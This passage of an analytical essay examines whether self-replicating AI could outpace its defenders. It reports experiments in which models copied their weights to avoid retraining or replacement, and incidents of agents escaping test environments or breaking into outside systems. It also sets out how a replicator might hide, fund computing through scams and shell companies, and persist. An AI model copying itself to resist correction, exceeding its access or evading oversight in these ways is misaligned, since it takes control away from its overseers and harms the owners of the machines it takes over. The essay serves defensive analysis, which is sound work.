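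The median expert expected AI to provide this much help in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Both forecasts predate Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was much better than earlier models at developing exploits, and Halstead and Righetti now call them conservative. They do not think AI has reached the level in their scenario, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available when they wrote. They could not rule out that such a version would reach it.

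### Whether AI systems try to copy themselves

AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, according to Air and colleagues, even though the success rate it measured rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. This is good evidence that models don't automatically become inclined to copy themselves as they become better able to. But AISI tested only certain situations, and other researchers have found some in which models do try.

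Air and colleagues cite several tests in which models tried to copy themselves. In one study, over half the models tested attempted to replicate when they controlled a group of machines and were under pressure to keep a service running. In another, some models tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that a new model would replace them. Researchers also trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then took the opportunity to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition.

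In each of these cases, the researchers deliberately gave the model a reason to copy itself, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. The results do show that a model can attempt to copy itself without a direct instruction. Air and colleagues worry that training models to pursue long-term goals will make such reasons more common, since an agent cannot finish its task if it is shut down.

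Conflict between agents can have a similar effect. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a 2026 test in which agents, unaware of each other, had to translate the same software into different programming languages. Within four hours they had written self-replicating malware to stop their rivals, again without being asked to. Writing a small program that copies itself is much easier than copying a large model.

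There seems to be no publicly known case of an AI system spreading its own model across the internet outside an experiment. The closest incidents involved only some of the steps. In December 2025, scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had escaped its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

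Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and in July 2026 disclosed three incidents, or about one in 47,000 runs, in which a model had broken into the live systems of outside organizations. Pixel Envy's *Fuck Everything, Says Anthropic, We Have Three Models Hacking Infrastructure* quotes the announcement. The runs were cybersecurity tests, so the models were already looking for ways into computers, and the incidents are better evidence that the tests were poorly contained than that the models tend to escape.

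The first search had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts. A developer can search transcripts only from models that run on systems it can monitor, which excludes open-weight models that others have downloaded. The replicators in these experiments all spread open-weight models.

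## Whether an AI replicator could outpace its defenders

In most tests of self-copying AI, nobody was trying to stop it. Outside a laboratory somebody would, and the history of public health gives some reason to expect them to succeed. The optimistic argument is:

1. Organized responses have held down dangerous replicators.
2. They did so by acting within a few generations and by finding defences the replicator could not escape.
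3. Defenders against self-copying AI would be similarly placed.
4. So they would probably hold it down.

### The first two premises

The first premise is true of smallpox and SARS, but less clearly true of HIV, which spread for decades, or of COVID-19, which still circulates although vaccines have made it much less deadly. Whether such outcomes count as holding a replicator down depends on how much harm the remaining copies do. The Conficker infections that remained did little harm, because the worm's creators had abandoned it. Surviving copies of a capable AI model could be far more dangerous. They could also improve without evolving, by downloading a better open-weight model whenever a company released one.

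Responders have sometimes succeeded with only one of the two advantages in the second premise. Responders to SARS acted quickly but had no vaccine. Measles vaccination worked even though it began centuries after the virus started circulating. Defenders against the Slammer worm were too slow and had patched too few machines. WannaCry mostly stopped because its creators had left a way to switch it off.

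The clearest successes also came against diseases that were easier to contain. SARS patients became most infectious after they fell ill, and smallpox had no animal host and caused a rash that a child could recognize. The argument works only if an AI replicator would resemble SARS or smallpox more than HIV or Slammer, so most of the dispute is about the third premise.

### One copy doubling every hour

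Suppose an AI starts with one running copy and the number of copies doubles every hour. That is close to the pace in Palisade Research's tests, where each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, although the researchers had chosen the targets. After 33 hours there would be 2³³ copies, or 8.6 billion, more than one for every person alive. Organizations that find an intruder themselves typically take about nine days. If defenders took ten days to notice the AI, the calculation would give more copies than atoms in the Earth.

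An AI replicator could not keep doubling indefinitely, because each copy needs a machine that can run the model and that the replicator can get into. If there were 100,000 such machines, a replicator that doubled every hour would fill them in about 17 hours and then stop spreading. The supply of machines would determine the size of the outbreak, and defenders can reduce that supply in advance.

They can also shorten the time each copy survives. If copies double every d days when nobody removes them, and each lasts an average of τ (tau) days before someone disconnects it, then

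R = ln 2 × τ / d.

If copies spend most of their time looking for new machines, securing a share of the suitable machines lowers R by the same proportion. To stop the growth, defenders must then secure a share of 1 − 1/R, the same formula as for herd immunity. The table assumes that copies survive for ten days.

| Doubling time | Time to fill 100,000 machines | R | Share of machines to secure |
|---|---|---|---|
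| 1 hour | 17 hours | 166 | 99.4% |
| 8 hours | 5.5 days | 21 | 95% |
| 1 day | 17 days | 6.9 | 86% |
| 3 days | 50 days | 2.3 | 57% |

Defenders couldn't realistically secure 99.4 percent of suitable machines, but they might secure 57 percent, and three days is within the range that Anthropic's Zhou and Freeman expect for a replicator on household devices.

Reducing the supply of suitable machines also gives defenders more time. With hourly doubling and plenty of machines, they would have to disconnect the average copy within about 87 minutes. If they had already secured 90 percent of the machines, they would have more than 14 hours. The gain is smaller if copying takes longer than searching, but a smaller supply still limits the final size of the outbreak.

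Cloud companies are well placed to limit the computing power available to an AI replicator, because they own many of the suitable machines and can check customers or cut them off. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that once dangerous systems have been trained, governments would need to focus on inference, or running trained models. Restricting new training would do little to stop a model that is already spreading. The paper mainly covers measures that governments would set up before an emergency.

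### A replicator that pays for its computers

A replicator might be able to buy or rent computers instead of breaking into them. In 2024 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, analysed how AI agents outside human control could earn money and do this, and found no decisive barrier to it happening on a large scale. METR estimated that such agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 percent of the market for business email scams, in which criminals impersonate a manager or supplier to redirect payments. The agents could use shell companies to get past a seller's identity checks, or buy graphics cards made for gaming. METR also thought that competent agents could use known methods to hide most of their computing from the authorities.

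METR's scenario requires many things to go right for the agents, and its authors disagreed about how important the threat was. The scenario predates the experiments of 2025 and 2026, but those experiments provide little evidence about whether a replicator could earn enough to pay for its computers month after month.

Some AI safety researchers doubt that replication is very dangerous in itself, but still see it as a useful warning sign, because a model that can survive on its own can probably do other dangerous things. On this view, the most worrying case is a replicator that can also train better successors. If AI companies then slowed down for safety, the escaped copies might overtake them.

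### Planning, hiding and coming back

A virus mutates at random, but an AI replicator could read the same security notices as its defenders. Guan and colleagues argue that a worm like theirs could start using a newly published flaw within hours, before most organizations install the patch. Keeping flaws secret until a patch is ready may also help less than it used to. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack.

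Layered defences would also be weaker against an AI replicator than against a virus, because the replicator can plan. It would still have to find out what the defences were, and its failed attempts might reveal it.

Guan's worm left obvious traces. It communicated through unusual network channels, added its own login keys to machines and tried stolen passwords on one computer after another. It had no tools for hiding, but the researchers warn that a real attacker could use the model to delete records and imitate normal traffic. R is proportional to how long each copy lasts, so if hiding let copies survive twice as long, R would double.

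Surviving copies could also restart an outbreak. Unlike smallpox virus, a replicator could leave dormant files on backup drives and switched-off computers. If it used an open-weight model, someone could download the model again and start over even after defenders had removed every copy.

A replicator could also interfere with the response. Conficker blocked infected computers from reaching security companies' websites. A more capable program might attack the email systems and update servers that defenders rely on.

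Defenders might also waste time blaming each other. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who was responsible emerged as key to shaping the international response. A doctor can isolate a patient without knowing where the virus came from, but a government may be unwilling to share information with a rival it suspects of launching an attack.

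### What defenders have in their favour

Planning and hiding require a capable model, and capable models are conspicuous. Their files are large, and a running copy keeps an expensive processor busy, so the owner may notice that the machine has slowed down or the bill has gone up. A small model could run on devices that nobody watches, but it would plan less well. An attacker therefore has to give up some ability to stay hidden, although this sacrifice shrinks as small models improve.

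Copies of the same model also share its weaknesses. If the weights are public, defenders can run the model in a laboratory to find out which decoys attract it and which messages make it stop. An attacker could train away a model's refusals but might not know about its other weaknesses. Defenders would learn less from these tests if copies installed different models.

Computers are easier to treat than people because an administrator can disconnect a server, erase it and restore it from a backup. Good network design can also slow a replicator, whatever method it uses. In Guan's test network, every machine could reach every other, which the researchers describe as a worst case. They recommend dividing networks into small segments and checking permission for every request.

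*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a more ambitious RAND proposal to protect US infrastructure even against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If it worked, the plan would also protect against a hostile government or company using such an AI, since the safeguards would not depend on who gave the orders. But a replicator could survive on other machines even if power stations and hospitals were safe from it.

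*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what a government could do if a rogue AI had already spread around the world. The government could release a specialized AI to hunt the copies, try to shut down the global internet, or explode a nuclear weapon at high altitude to damage electronics with the electromagnetic pulse. All three might fail and could do enormous harm. Shutting down the internet would also cut defenders off from each other. No government is likely to try any of these until it is desperate, and by then copies may be in many places.

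### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can use AI to find software flaws before attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, to search important software. Within about a month they and Anthropic had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

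Anthropic also searched open-source software, whose code is public and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
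| Patched | 629 |

More than half of the reported flaws went straight to maintainers without outside review, so some may not be real. Maintainers had patched only about 12 percent of the reported flaws. In May they had patched 75 of the 530 most serious ones, or 14 percent. Anthropic said then that it was early in the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws and that the company was probably missing some patches. The first explanation is weaker six months later, although new reports have kept arriving. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

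The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the May figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has an interest in making its model look impressive, but it also has a good reason to withhold details of flaws that attackers could still use. It has since published details of many flaws that maintainers have had time to fix.

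Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he writes that in February he stopped paying rewards for bug reports because of a flood of false ones written by AI. The reports then became much better, which made them slower to assess. Each now takes hours or days, and few include a fix. Once he has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

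Stenberg also receives duplicate reports from people running the same tools, so attackers with those tools can probably find the same flaws. They may already know about flaws that defenders have yet to patch.

AI can also write patches, but someone has to check them. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers (2026) interviewed a co-author of a study of how often such patches work. The result in the title suggests that automatic repair could leave many machines exposed while their owners believe they are safe.

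*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that publicly disclosed software flaws in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 in its July update, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install patches. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, apparently because rushed patches were breaking things. If so, organizations will have good reason to test patches for longer, which would give attackers more time.

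Some evidence from Linux, the operating system on most servers, suggests that repair may be catching up. Maintainers facing nearly 2,000 flaws per release described themselves as "completely overwhelmed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. But in September the company behind Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, moved to updates every two weeks to deliver fixes faster, as Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports.

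By November, Linux creator Linus Torvalds saw signs that the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that one part of the system had received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. But Linux has far more skilled maintainers than most open-source projects. Days later, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, warned that a "vulnerability tsunami" was still a few months away and that there would not be time to patch critical infrastructure.

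Discovery of flaws is therefore well ahead of repair in much open-source software. Companies that own their code can move faster, and customers of one Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Defenders may gain in the long run, since they can remove old flaws and use AI to catch new ones before release. The danger is greatest in the meantime, and even a finished patch protects only the systems on which people have installed it.

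### COVID-19 as a guide to institutions

Good tools are of little use if institutions react too late. In 2020, AI safety researchers argued about whether COVID-19 showed that institutions would react too late to a "slow takeoff", in which AI becomes very powerful over years rather than days or weeks.

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, argued that a slow AI takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved. Many people expected a slow takeoff to be safer because society could learn from experience, heed warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem. She argued that governments had these advantages with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. They had seen SARS and had clear warnings by February 2020, yet many lost a month when they could have stocked up on protective equipment and expanded testing. As late as March, some people were still publishing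 articles that dismissed the disease as no worse than flu.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the pandemic had raised many new problems, whereas the causes of dangerous behaviour in AI would probably stay much the same as systems improved. Other commenters objected that governments had failed at problems they already understood, such as approving tests quickly, and Shah conceded that this weakened his point. He still argued that institutions, which had taken about two months to act on COVID-19, had been too slow for a virus but would be fast enough if AI developed over years. He also argued that people working on AI could try to prevent dangerous systems from being built, whereas nobody could expect to prevent every new disease.

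Matthew Barnett thought the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff, since the virus appeared suddenly. He argued that the effects of gradually improving AI would be as obvious as those of cars. Krakovna answered that COVID-19 had followed several other epidemics and years of expert warnings. She also doubted that visible AI would make people worry about more powerful AI, because someone with a harmless household robot might take it as evidence that the fears were exaggerated. Another commenter expected AI risk to become a partisan issue, which would make it easy for a dangerous system to find human allies.

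Krakovna later noted that Britain delayed restrictions against the Alpha variant even though officials knew that early action worked better, and that several countries banned travel when Omicron was already spreading at home. But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which suggested that institutions can improve with practice.

*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* draws lessons from the whole COVID-19 pandemic. It advises people to expect a middling outcome, between excellent government and total disaster, and predicts that advanced AI will be as impossible to eradicate as the virus. A critic replied that this is no comfort if the middling outcome is itself a catastrophe. The objection is fair, because the typical result of past crises is a poor guide to a threat that may be much worse than any of them.

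Shah's point about time applies more to preparing for an AI replicator than to responding to one. Governments may have years to secure machines and practise disconnecting them, but once an outbreak starts they could have less time than they had with COVID-19. His point about prevention is stronger. A developer can test a model's ability to copy itself before releasing the weights and can decide not to release them, but it can't take them back once people have downloaded the model.

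### When each side would win

How much adaptation helps a replicator depends on how long each new method of spreading works. Suppose copies double every three days while they have a working method and cannot spread without one. If defenders take ten days to block each method and the replicator finds a new one every 30 days, the outbreak shrinks over time as long as defenders remove the average copy within 13 days. If the replicator finds a new method every ten days, it always has one that works, and defenders must remove the average copy within 4.3 days. If it finds one every 30 days but defenders block each in five days, they have 26 days to remove the average copy.

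Defenders would probably win if the replicator needed large, scarce machines and most of their owners could detect and disconnect a copy within days. The defenders would also need defences, such as divided networks, that work against unfamiliar methods of spreading, and enough cooperation to keep removing copies after the first success. They could then win even if they found each new method more slowly than the replicator did, because a method is useless to a replicator that has no machines to spread to.

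The replicator would probably win if it could run well on ordinary devices or pay for its own computing, and if its copies could stay hidden for weeks. It would also have the advantage if it could find new ways into systems faster than people installed patches. In these cases, the hourly example would overstate the replicator's speed, but defenders could still lose to copies that doubled every few days.

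Defenders might also keep R near 1 without removing the last copies, as happened with Conficker. That would be tolerable if the remaining copies stayed weak. But if they could install better models as companies released them, defenders would have to keep improving just to hold the number of copies steady.
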